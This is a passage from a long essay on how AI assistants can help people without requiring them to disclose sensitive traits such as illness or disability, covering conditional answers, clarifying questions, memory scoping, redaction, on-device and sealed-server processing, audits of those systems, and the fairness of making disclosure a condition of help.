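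The rule works because the restaurant needs to know only about the dog. Under this law, a dog trained to pick up dropped objects is a service animal, but one that only comforts its owner by being there isn't. Staff can tell which kind a dog is from a description of what it's trained to do, without learning the owner's diagnosis.

The precedent protects privacy only partly. Staff still learn that the customer has a disability, because they may ask that directly, and some tasks also reveal the diagnosis. *Frequently Asked Questions about Service Animals and the ADA* gives the examples of a dog that alerts its owner to high or low blood sugar and a dog that detects seizures. Describing either task strongly suggests diabetes or epilepsy. A need reveals a trait when few people without the trait share that need, so a request for step-free places reveals much less.

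An assistant can avoid learning a user's specific condition by asking a broader question that separates only the cases needing different answers. Before answering a question about a fast, for example, it could ask, "Has a doctor ever told you not to skip meals?" People with diabetes, a past eating disorder or a difficult pregnancy might all say yes without revealing which applies to them. The assistant doesn't need to know, since it would advise all of them to see their doctor first.

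### Defaults that already suit more people

The user planning the day out might not mention mobility at all. The assistant can still suggest the castle and add that a lift serves the main floor. It can suggest the old town walls, note that every entrance has steps, and offer a flat riverside path instead. For lunch, it can list both a street-level café and the cellar restaurant. The user picks the castle, the river and the café. They may use a wheelchair, have a toddler with them or dislike cellars, but the assistant doesn't know why they chose those places.

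Accessible formatting works the same way. If answers read cleanly aloud by default, with no stray symbols, blind users don't have to reveal their blindness by mentioning a screen reader.

Defaults have an advantage over questions because they also help people who wouldn't have thought to ask. They take the provider some effort and give everyone else a few extra words to read. An inclusive default, such as adding step-free information, takes nothing away from people who climb stairs. A cautious default, such as telling everybody not to fast, would protect people on insulin but give everyone else the wrong answer.

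This method fails where people's needs conflict, such as when some need a simplified explanation and others need the detail. In those cases, a visible choice between a short version and a full one works better than any single default. Choosing the short version reveals little about a user, because many people choose it when they are in a hurry.

Defaults also rely on facts the assistant may not have, such as whether the castle's lift is working. An assistant that can't confirm step-free access should say so, because a wheelchair user can't tell whether silence means there are no steps or that nobody checked.

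### Invitations that give a reason

Someone asks for a plan to train for their first 10-kilometre run. The assistant writes the plan and adds, "Weeks three and five include hill sprints, which put a sudden load on the heart and knees. I can replace them if you need to avoid that, and you don't have to say why." The user replies, "No sprints, please," and gets a revised plan.

An invitation to disclose doesn't delay the answer the way an upfront question does, so users who ignore it still have a plan. The reason given for the invitation also provides much of what a conditional answer would, because someone with a heart condition now knows which sessions to skip, even if they never reply.

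Where the invitation appears makes a large difference to whether people respond. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which people asked an assistant about their own health. When the assistant asked its questions before giving an answer, all ten participants answered at least one. In the next study, a different version scattered its questions through long answers, and only one participant in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one called them "rhetorical". When the researchers later moved the questions into a column separate from the answer, users began responding to them again.

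Users must also be able to refuse an invitation to disclose. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) warn that an assistant trained to ask questions could request personal information that the task doesn't need. They recommend limiting what it may ask for, auditing questions that touch on sensitive attributes, and giving users a clear option to decline.

### What a question is worth

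An example with invented numbers can show when asking is better than giving a conditional answer. Suppose one in ten people who ask about a 24-hour fast takes a drug that makes fasting dangerous. A "yes" is worth +10 to someone who can fast safely and −100 to someone who can't. A "no" is worth 0 to both.

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) | −1 |
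| Always says no | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about the drug, then answers | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Gives a conditional answer, which costs each reader 1 point of effort | 9 − 1 | 8 |
| Gives the same conditional answer, but a fifth of those at risk skim past the condition | 8 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 | 6 |

If everyone reads the conditional answer carefully, disclosure adds only 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if the loss of privacy counts for less than that. If a fifth of those at risk skim past the condition but would answer a direct question, asking adds 3 points. Most of the benefit of disclosure in this example therefore comes from helping readers who would otherwise miss the condition.

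These averages combine people who take the drug, who have something to reveal, with people who don't. With careful reading, being asked saves each person 1 point of effort, so the question helps people who take the drug only if answering it loses them less than 1 point of privacy. The other nine askers also save a point each, and they give up almost nothing by answering no. A provider that looked only at the average would therefore approve the question even if the person at risk lost 9 points of privacy. If people skim, a fifth of those at risk would lose 100 points each when they aren't asked. Being asked is then worth 21 points to a person at risk, which would justify a much larger loss of privacy.

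The value of asking also depends on accurate answers. If one in ten of the people at risk answered no, out of fear or because they didn't recognise the drug's name, the value would fall from 9 to 8, and asking would no longer be better than a conditional answer that the user reads carefully. An assistant can guard against this by asking and also stating the condition in its reply.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when to ask the user a question. Using several possible goals the user might have, it estimates how much an answer would improve its response. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of the question, which includes the user's effort in reading and replying. Loss of privacy could be added to that burden in the same way.

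On a test of household tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the system often calculated that asking would add nothing. This approach suits film recommendations, which people can easily reject, but not the fast, where the user might need an ambulance before the mistake is corrected.

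### How often assistants ask

Current assistants rarely ask clarifying questions, even when a request is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. They then made vaguer versions of 250 complete requests and sent them to several models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in only 1.6% to 10.8% of cases. In the Google studies, the ordinary version of Gemini asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies to people with health questions.

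Models may detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it in their answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on factual questions with more than one possible meaning. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they only had to respond, they nearly always answered directly, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The gap between detecting ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments came from a bias toward that label. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

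HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, sorts health conversations into seven themes. One of them, context-seeking, tests whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), models most often omitted the patient's past medical history, where many sensitive traits would come up. Even the models that performed better had omission rates of 62% to 69%.

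Newer models aren't always better either. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) rescored models on HealthBench's mental health conversations and found that the newest model in each leading family did slightly worse than its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, for example, compared with 0.620 for Claude Opus 5. These scores cover every skill in the benchmark, so the drop may have nothing to do with asking.

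Training can teach a model to ask for missing information. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, by rewarding questions that brought out information the final answer needed. The share of vague requests it asked about rose from 2% to between 88% and 91%, while it asked about only 5.2% of complete requests. When simply instructed to ask more, the untrained model asked about fewer than half of the vague requests and 42.8% of the complete ones. Asking about so many complete requests would irritate users and collect facts for no purpose.

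### Whether the answers improve

The clearest gains come from diagnosis. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between a patient and a chatbot. It uses a medical database to list the illnesses that fit the complaint, then asks up to five questions to tell them apart. The paper reports tests on 1,034 simulated patients with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' first choice was the exact diagnosis in at most 11% of cases without the questions and in 58% to 71% with them. Having the model reword the patient's request first made little difference, because rewording can't supply a missing fact.

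The exact-match figures overstate the software's benefit, since a chatbot that answered "sinusitis" instead of "viral sinusitis" would have failed. On a looser match by standard disease group, the models' accuracy rose from between 27% and 46% to about 80%, still a large gain. But the simulated patients always answered yes-or-no questions correctly, and the software is sensitive to even one wrong answer. In a second test, on whether foods were safe for people with particular conditions, it asked an average of about six questions and as many as eleven. A real person might not tolerate that many, and each reply to a health question discloses more information.

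Models also give better advice when reminded of what they haven't been told about the user. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models a blank checklist of things that might be true of the user, such as health problems, money worries, dependants and deadlines, without revealing any more facts about them. In 300 pairings of invented people with requests for advice, the models mentioned roughly twice as many relevant unknowns, and the share of answers containing harmful advice fell from 5–19% to 1–10%, depending on the model.

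Some answers became a little less useful because the models asked questions instead of answering. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4, supplying the answers to those questions more than made up for this. Unlike the checklist, stored facts made the models less cautious. With a short summary of the user and no checklist, every model noticed fewer gaps than it did with no information at all, and the models invented details in 4% to 12% of answers. Litvak and Liu acknowledge that a company could use the checklist as a list of personal facts to collect, so they recommend it only with the user's explicit consent.

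People in the Google studies liked being asked for context. In the largest study, 130 people put their own health questions to both an ordinary assistant and one that asked for context. They rated the one that asked as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. Participants judged how the conversation felt, not whether the advice was right, and the study excluded mental health, where people may be most reluctant to answer.

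Agents that carry out tasks benefit less. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds asked nine agents to do the same 74 jobs on websites. When the users phrased requests in their own words, the agents completed 36% less of the work. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Neither requiring one agent, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile was enough to recover the loss. In most of the failures, the agents worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong.

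Answering a question can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people prepared recommendations on everyday decisions such as renting a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement that the person had stated, such as a delivery deadline. People who had answered questions read for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were most likely to miss a fault in the part of the recommendation that a question had covered.

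Someone who has just told an assistant that they use insulin may therefore check its meal plan less closely for sugar than someone who hasn't mentioned it. The calculation above assumed that the assistant always uses the answer correctly. If it sometimes doesn't, asking is worth less than 9. But the study wasn't about health, and people may read more carefully when their own health is at stake.

### When the user can't answer

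All four methods rely to some extent on users knowing their own case. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of AI help with software, notes that even a question about something important is of little practical use if the user can't answer it. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes will honestly say they don't have it, and will skip the part of a conditional answer meant for people who do.

Advice that depends on signs reaches more of these people than advice that depends on diagnoses. The assistant could add to its fasting answer, "Stop and eat something if you become shaky, sweaty or confused." Anybody can apply that, but only after the fast has begun. A sign people can check beforehand is better. "Have you felt faint when you missed a meal?" would catch some of the same people in time.

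Other users know the fact but don't realize it matters, like the ChatGPT user who had had intestinal surgery and asked about muscle toning without mentioning it. A conditional answer that mentioned abdominal surgery or a question about past operations would have helped this person.

### When the trait shapes the whole answer

Sometimes the request is about the trait itself. Someone who wants help telling their parents they are gay has to tell the assistant too, unless they pretend to be asking for a friend.

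In other cases the trait changes nearly every line of the answer. A week's menu for someone with advanced kidney disease may have to limit salt, potassium, phosphate, protein and fluids together, by amounts that depend on the stage of the disease. A conditional answer would amount to several separate menus. The user could list the limits without naming the illness, but a dietitian or a language model would immediately recognise kidney disease from the list.

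The user could instead ask for an ordinary menu, a diabetic one and a kidney one, and keep only the last. This hides the illness from anyone who reads the chat, but it triples the length of the answer, and a follow-up question about potassium would give the illness away. Someone who needs such a menu every week will usually do better to name the illness.

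## Can an assistant use a trait without the provider keeping it?

When someone mentions their kidney disease to get a weekly menu, the model has to read those words while it writes. The menu would be just as good if the provider deleted the words afterwards, never learned who typed them, or never held a readable copy. Each of these requires a different technique and protects the user from different people.

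### Temporary chats

A temporary chat mainly keeps a conversation separate from the user's other conversations. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it stays out of the chat history, adds nothing to memory and doesn't train OpenAI's models, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A partner who borrows the laptop won't see the user's illness mentioned in the chat history, but OpenAI may still have a record of it. On a work account the employer may have it too, because eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days.

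A court can override the 30-day limit. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that a US federal court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to retain temporary and deleted chats, and that the order was still in force that August.

The drawback is that the kidney patient has to explain the illness again next week. ChatGPT has offered a compromise since late August 2026, when Notebookcheck (2026) found it even on a free account. Before the first message, the user chooses whether the temporary chat may read existing memories. If it may, ChatGPT can use its record of the kidney disease without storing today's questions. If not, it ignores memory, except that OpenAI may draw on limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can be used for memory and training under the account's usual settings.

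### Memory with walls around it

Confining memory to one project or topic lets an assistant draw on earlier conversations, which a temporary chat does not. In August 2025 OpenAI added an option that limits ChatGPT's memory to a single project, so the patient could discuss the menus and the illness only there. ChatGPT would then not have access to the illness in the patient's other conversations, including when it writes letters, but OpenAI would still have the information.

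Keeping a project's information separate from other chats also blocks useful connections. Ibuprofen can damage kidneys that already work poorly. If a patient mentions their kidney disease only inside the project and asks about a headache outside it, the assistant won't have the information it needs to warn them.

A weaker version sorts memories under headings but lets the model read them all. Hannoon and colleagues found that their best headings cut leakage by 8.8 percentage points. Dividing each heading into subheadings cut leakage by only 4.2 points, so finer sorting isn't necessarily better.

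*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for assistants that talk to several people on their owner's behalf. The system labels each fact with its audience, meaning the people present when the assistant recorded it. Before the model writes anything, software checks who is in the current conversation and admits a fact only if everyone present was in its audience. If the software can't tell who is present, it admits only public facts.

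Suppose the patient discusses the illness alone with the assistant, which later joins a group chat with the patient's colleagues. The colleagues weren't in the original audience, so the model never receives the fact and can't reveal it. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact got through. That result follows from the rule, as Liu acknowledges, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly.

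The rule doesn't protect the tenant's boiler letter where it was most exposed, when a user privately asks for a draft. Only the user is present then, so the model that writes the letter can use every stored fact. Liu leaves the assistant's later actions out of scope. The rule can also withhold too much. If the patient told a sister and a brother about the illness in separate chats, the assistant couldn't mention it in a group chat with both, although both know.

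### Removing details before they leave the device

Software on the user's phone or computer can edit a message before sending it. If the user wants help with a letter, the software might replace "Dr Almeida at the Lisbon clinic" with "[doctor] at [clinic]", send the edited request, and put the real names back into the finished letter, so the provider doesn't receive them.

This hides the person's identity but not their illness. To hide the illness too, the software would have to replace "stage 4 kidney disease" with something vaguer, such as "a health condition", and the menu would then be useless.

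Without personal facts, advice for Kempermann and colleagues' most vulnerable clients scored about one point lower out of 7, and answers in Wu and colleagues' tests scored just over one point lower out of 5. Neither team tested a redaction tool, so these figures only estimate how much scores would drop if a tool removed all personal facts. Removing only names should lower scores far less, since safe potassium limits, for example, don't depend on the patient's name.

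Some details are both identifying and useful. Kempermann and colleagues' profiles included age and income, which a cautious tool might remove, and the 17-year-old who had recovered from anorexia needed an assistant that knew her age. A tool that let users see each proposed change could sometimes avoid removing useful details, but users would have to recognise which facts matter, and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that this is difficult.

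Redaction also achieves little for someone who has logged in. The provider can replace "[name]" with the name on the account.

### Asking without an account

People can use some assistants without logging in. One participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues uses ChatGPT this way to avoid a profile. The company still receives the device's IP address, which can help identify a household or an employer.

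A relay run by another company can hide that address. The relay sees where a message came from but can't read it, and the provider can read the message but sees only the relay's address. WhatsApp's private AI features use a relay run by the internet company Fastly, according to *Public Report* (2025), an assessment by the security firm NCC Group. Google also uses relays, along with anonymous tokens that let a server confirm a request is legitimate without identifying the account that sent it.

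NCC Group also tested Google's relay and found a timing flaw that could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once that an attacker would struggle to single anyone out.

Anonymous access doesn't make answers worse in a single conversation, but the assistant usually won't remember that conversation later. Anonymity also can't protect people who identify themselves in what they type. Anonymity and redaction are therefore weak protections unless used together.

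### Models that run on the device

If the model runs on the user's own phone, the question never has to leave the phone, so the company can't read it, lose it in a breach or hand it to a court.

In June, Apple (2026) announced the largest consumer product of this type, Siri AI, a new version of its assistant. It uses models on the device for some requests and Apple's servers for others. Apple explains in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the servers handle work too complex for the models on the device, such as difficult reasoning. Keeping every request on the phone would make some answers worse, because a phone has room only for a small model. A question about kidney disease and several medicines may need a larger one.

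The hardware is also expensive. Siri AI requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro or one of the iPhone 16 models, and Apple's most capable on-device model requires even newer hardware. People who want to hide a debt from a company are among the least likely to own such a phone.

Availability also depends on location. Apple isn't initially offering Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, though it will be available there on Macs. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, arguing that regulators would make it give rival assistants direct access to users' private data. Apple has a commercial interest in this dispute. Whoever is right, iPhone users covered by the GDPR have to wait for a technical protection that Americans can get.

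Running a model on a device doesn't keep conversations private from other people who use that device. Apple's new Siri app saves conversations and syncs them across a user's devices through iCloud, so a question about kidneys typed on a phone can also appear on the family iPad if both use the same account.

### Servers the operator can't read

Encrypted messaging works because the company only carries messages between two people who can read them. With a chatbot, the company's server is the recipient, so it normally has to read the question to answer it.

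Confidential computing tries to let the server answer without letting the company read the question:

1. The server's processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory, so the people who run the machine can't look inside.
2. As software loads into the sealed area, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it. Changing the code changes the fingerprint.
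3. The processor signs the fingerprint, and the user's phone compares it with the published fingerprints of approved software.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the question so that only the sealed area can open it. The model answers there, and the system discards the text.

A server can run a much larger model than a phone, so the kidney patient gives up little answer quality within a conversation. Apple uses the method for its most demanding tasks. If the system discards everything, though, the patient has to explain the condition again next time, and the provider can't learn from bad answers.

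Meta offers the method in a general chatbot. In May 2026, the company announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, and promised that not even Meta could read the conversations. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported in August that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context, and that Meta was still rolling the feature out.

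Google uses the same approach for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings (Google's *Private AI Compute*). Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, launched a smaller service, an assistant named Confer. It runs entirely on open source software, and users can verify cryptographically that the server is running that software (Goodin 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). OpenAI's long-term roadmap for ChatGPT includes encryption on the user's device.

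### What the auditors found

The protection depends on how reliable the fingerprint is. Before launching WhatsApp's private AI processing, on which it later built Incognito Chat, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe.

One flaw was that the server read a settings file after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used the file to load code that recorded every message, and users' phones would still have received a valid fingerprint. Another was that the server's proof of identity was not tied to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into the sealed area once could have copied that proof and used it indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

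Meta fixed both flaws. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, with an explanation. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work if engineers get hundreds of details right, and warned that other companies' systems probably have similar flaws. It also noted that the hardware doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and that outsiders still can't completely reproduce the software to check it.

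The public record of fingerprints also needs checking. TechRepublic cites a report by the security firm Secorizon, which looked at 40 sections of the log meant to let outsiders verify Meta's system. Thirty hadn't moved past their starting state and ten had never been set up. This doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, but the check meant to prove that it couldn't may not have been working in May.

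Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's review, but NCC Group (2025) excluded the phone apps and the underlying AMD platform that seals the data. Users therefore can't learn from the review whether that platform keeps their data sealed.

| Service | Where the model runs | What the provider can keep | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Ordinary servers | A copy for up to 30 days | The user relies on OpenAI's policy |
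| Incognito Chat (Meta) | Sealed servers | Nothing readable, according to Meta | Two firms reviewed the system behind it before the feature existed |
| Siri AI (Apple) | The device, or sealed servers for harder requests | Nothing from the sealed servers, according to Apple | Apple lets researchers inspect the server software |
| Private AI Compute (Google) | Sealed servers | Nothing readable, according to Google | NCC Group reviewed most of the system but not the AMD platform |
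| Confer | Sealed servers | Nothing readable, by design | Users can check the open source software |

Few people will inspect a fingerprint themselves. On WhatsApp, the user's phone inspects it, using an app that Meta also wrote. This is still much better than relying on a policy, because a company could cheat only through software that outsiders can examine.

Another person can also give an AI what a user wrote. If a patient's sister asked an AI to summarise a family chat, she would be sharing the patient's messages about dialysis. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) therefore sets the aim of letting people keep their most sensitive chats out of AI features.

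### Whether users care who reads it

The best evidence that these differences matter to users comes from the American Foundation for the Blind. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed answers the Foundation collected in 2025 from 622 people who use AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these, 458 were disabled and 290 were blind or had low vision.

Sixty percent of users preferred an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If a technology company received the images, 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred the AI.

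The change is large, and it comes from who receives the images, not how well they are read. Disabled users were choosing between a tool that shared their images and a person, so the result doesn't mean that 83% would refuse the tool. A blind person who lives alone may have nobody to ask. The question also described a tool that works as promised, whereas real users have to decide whether to believe a company.

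Accuracy also matters to the blind and low-vision users, 21% of whom reported an AI mistake that had hurt them. One asked an AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. A private tool that used a small model and misread more labels could therefore be worse for them than a less private one. Sealed servers are promising because they don't require a smaller model.

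### Sealed Mode

In March 2026 Christakis proposed combining several of these protections in what he calls Sealed Mode. An assistant would have a clearly labelled entrance for high-stakes topics, such as "Health & Wellbeing". The provider couldn't use conversations there for training or advertising, would delete them quickly, and couldn't have staff read random samples. Encryption and sealed servers would back up these rules where possible, so users wouldn't have to rely only on the provider's promises.

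Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a health profile with the user's permission. The user could view and delete the profile, and it would never leave the sealed area. The kidney patient could get both the weekly menu and the warning about ibuprofen, provided they asked about their headache in Sealed Mode.

Christakis expects the objection that people would use the sealed area to hide abuse. He would limit it to health questions and run automated checks inside it, with staff reading a conversation only when a serious trigger occurs, under documented criteria. The limit would stop someone from using the area to write a phishing email. It would be much less effective against someone asking about poisons, because that looks like a health question. It also leaves out people who want help with debt or immigration, though Christakis thinks the idea could extend to legal advice. The provider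 would also learn that an account has a health question when its user opens the area.

A harder objection is that a user in crisis might describe a plan to kill themselves to a system whose operator can't see it. In the BBC's *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot*, a cybersecurity expert raised the related worry that if a conversation using Meta's feature goes badly wrong, the company has no history to examine and may escape responsibility.

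The model can still urge the person to call a crisis line, because it reads the message even if no employee does. Christakis would also let the system alert staff in the most serious cases, and OpenAI's roadmap pairs encryption with similar automated checks. An alert deliberately lets information out of the sealed area, and a company could later widen that exception. Confidential computing partly addresses this risk, because the code that decides what leaves the sealed area would be part of the fingerprinted software. If the company publishes that code, outsiders could notice a change.

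Alerts may also do harm, because people who fear that a company will report them may not mention suicidal thoughts at all. Nobody has measured whether alerts help more people than they discourage from speaking up. The best way to provide accountability is to keep a readable copy of the conversation on the user's device, as Christakis's suggestion of encrypting stored transcripts there would allow. The user or their family could then show what the assistant had said.

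The last objection is that the law may require companies to keep records, as the 2025 order to OpenAI did. Christakis replies that strong encryption and quick deletion leave less for a court to demand, though he doesn't promise anonymity from the law. A company that never held a readable copy can't hand one over, but a court or legislature could object to the design.

Meta's launch of Incognito Chat led Christakis to conclude that Sealed Mode had become a mass-market product, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Incognito Chat provides the secrecy he proposed, but not the rest of his proposal. It erases its context at the end of each session, so it can't keep a health profile. It protects the kidney patient's question better than a temporary chat does, but the patient still has to describe the illness again every week.

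### Settings that people don't know about

Most of the available protections work only if the user chooses them. In the study of real accounts by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 68% of active ChatGPT users didn't know that stored memories existed, so they couldn't turn them off, limit them or correct them.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found the same confusion in interviews with people who should have been better informed. One participant was unsure whether assistants had a memory function, and an AI researcher had never used it.

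The workings of the memory feature aren't obvious to users. OpenAI's help page in early 2026 told users they were in control and could teach ChatGPT something just by saying it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that users had asked for 4.64% of them. Dash and colleagues found a similar share, 4%, in a smaller study, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one sample.

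People who do check what an assistant has stored may be falsely reassured, because a general question such as "What do you know about me?" could return a short, harmless list that leaves out other stored facts. Jarin and colleagues found that asking assistants about particular facts uncovered, on average, 19 percentage points more of the stored facts than asking a general question. The gap reached 47 points for ChatGPT after the invented users had pasted in documents, but was only 3.6 for Claude.

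More switches wouldn't solve this, because the disabled users Taheri and colleagues interviewed tended to want control over where a fact could be used, how long it was kept and who could see it, rather than a switch for each message.

If most users don't know that memory exists, a provider can't assume they chose to leave it on. But if the provider turns it off for everyone, people who have never heard of memory won't turn it on and will miss its warnings. The provider could instead ask when a sensitive fact first comes up: "Should I remember your kidney disease for health questions, remember it everywhere, or forget it after this chat?" Users would then learn that memory exists and could choose its scope at a moment when the choice makes sense.

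Many people will ignore a question about whether the assistant should remember a sensitive trait, so the provider needs a default, and forgetting is the better one. Patients who have to repeat their illness notice the problem and can fix it, but they find out too late if a remembered illness turns up in a letter to an employer. Forgetting can also cause the assistant to omit a warning, which is just as hard to notice. The assistant can reduce that risk by mentioning kidney disease whenever anyone asks about ibuprofen, which adds a few words for other readers and requires no stored diagnosis.

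## When is it fair to make disclosure a condition of help?

Even if an assistant forgets a patient's kidney disease after every chat, the patient still has to mention it to get a suitable menu. EU law lets a provider use the fact for this purpose if the patient explicitly agrees, but a lawful condition can still be unfair. The argument against requiring disclosure runs like this:

1. A provider that offers an assistant to everyone owes each user adequate help.
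2. Users with unusual needs get adequate help only if they disclose a sensitive trait.
3. Disclosing it costs them something.
4. Users with typical needs get adequate help without paying that cost.
5. It is unfair to make people pay extra for the same help because of a trait they didn't choose.

The argument is much stronger for a question about lithium than for one about dinner.

### Does a company owe everyone an adequate answer?

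A shoe shop doesn't have to stock every size, and a company with a free chatbot might think it owes its users even less. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is a useful starting point for deciding which help people can claim as a matter of justice. Anderson rejects luck egalitarianism, the view that justice means compensating people for bad luck. She thinks a democratic society should guarantee everyone the conditions for living as a free and equal citizen, and leave people responsible for getting other goods themselves.

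One of her examples is a careless driver who injures her leg in a crash that kills her son. She may suffer far more from his death than from the injury, but society owes her treatment for the leg and no compensation for the grief. On this view, what people can claim depends on the kind of good, not on how much they suffer without it. Advice about medicines or a benefits claim resembles the leg treatment, but a dinner suggestion doesn't, even if the person cares a great deal about it.

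But Anderson describes what citizens owe each other through the state, and a software company isn't the state. Her theory does apply directly if a benefits office replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, because the office already had a duty to serve every claimant.

A private company's duties must come from other sources. One is safety, because a company that invites health questions can foresee that some users take lithium, just as an ibuprofen manufacturer can. Another is discrimination law, which already requires private businesses to adjust to disabled customers, for example by admitting service dogs to restaurants. American courts disagree about how far that law applies online, and it requires reasonable adjustments rather than equally good service in everything.

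The duty is stronger if people have nowhere else to get help. Roth and Wexler's *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* describes public defenders in San Francisco who risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases, and notes that some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer at all. For someone in that position, a chatbot may be the only source of legal advice. The state, not the chatbot company, has failed them, but a company that knows its users are in this position has more reason to be careful with its answers.

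The claim that everyone is entitled to adequate help holds up when mistakes would be dangerous or the service is essential, but it is weak for film and food recommendations.

### Do people with unusual needs have to disclose them?

Users often don't need to disclose a sensitive trait, because an AI can give conditional answers, ask broader questions or use better defaults instead. The need to disclose may also come from an unnecessary rule. The Mighty's *How 'Forced Disclosure' Harms Disabled People* (2021) gives the example of a teacher who bans laptops except for disabled students with an approved exemption. Any student who uses a laptop then reveals a disability to the whole class. The article suggests dividing the room into laptop and laptop-free sections and letting all students choose where to sit.

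An assistant would make the same mistake if it offered plain language only to users who tick "cognitive disability".

The kidney menu is different because no design can remove the need for the information. In such cases it makes little sense to object to the question, but the patient can still object to how the assistant asks it and what happens to the answer.

### Costs that remain when nothing leaks

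A disclosed trait may reach advertisers or lead to stereotyped advice. Philosophers and disability scholars describe other burdens, which people bear even if the listener keeps the secret.

Jonathan Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, considered someone who claims unemployment benefit when there are plenty of jobs. To qualify, the claimant has to show that nobody will hire them despite their best efforts. Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, quotes Wolff on "how demeaning it must be" to admit this to oneself and then convince others. Wolff thought that such a "shameful revelation" would hurt people even in a society committed to equality. He saw this as a reason to prefer unconditional benefits, although people who could easily find work would receive them too.

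Firth disagrees. She argues that people feel ashamed when they believe they lack a quality they need to have value as a person. In a truly egalitarian society, nobody would think a person's value depends on marketable talent, so a claimant without it would have nothing to be ashamed of. The same reasoning applies to illness. But Firth is defending a theory about an ideal society and draws only tentative lessons for real policy. Someone who tells an AI about their HIV or debt today lives among people who look down on both. Wolff also mentioned harms that don't depend on shame, such as claimants feeling distrusted because they constantly have to justify their claims.

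Talking to an assistant avoids much of this because it doesn't ask for evidence. The kidney patient gets the menu after typing one sentence, while Wolff's claimant has to make a convincing case. Half of the disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed found it easier to disclose to an assistant than to a person. Wolff's worry becomes much more serious if a provider demands proof.

Anderson thinks the insult comes from the reason for the help. She imagines a "State Equality Board" that sends compensation cheques with explanatory letters. The letter to disabled people says that their lives are less worth living than those of normal people. She argues that the scheme would be disrespectful even if the Board never sent the letters, because it rests on pity. Compassion is a response to someone's suffering, whereas pity involves judging the sufferer inferior to oneself. Anderson wants people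 to claim help as equals.

This matters for how an assistant phrases its questions. Asking "Which of these entrances would work for you?" treats steps as a fact about the building. Asking "Do you suffer from a condition that limits you?" makes the user claim a deficiency first, though both questions may produce the same list of restaurants. The writing assistant made a similar error when it changed "with multiple sclerosis" to "despite having multiple sclerosis."

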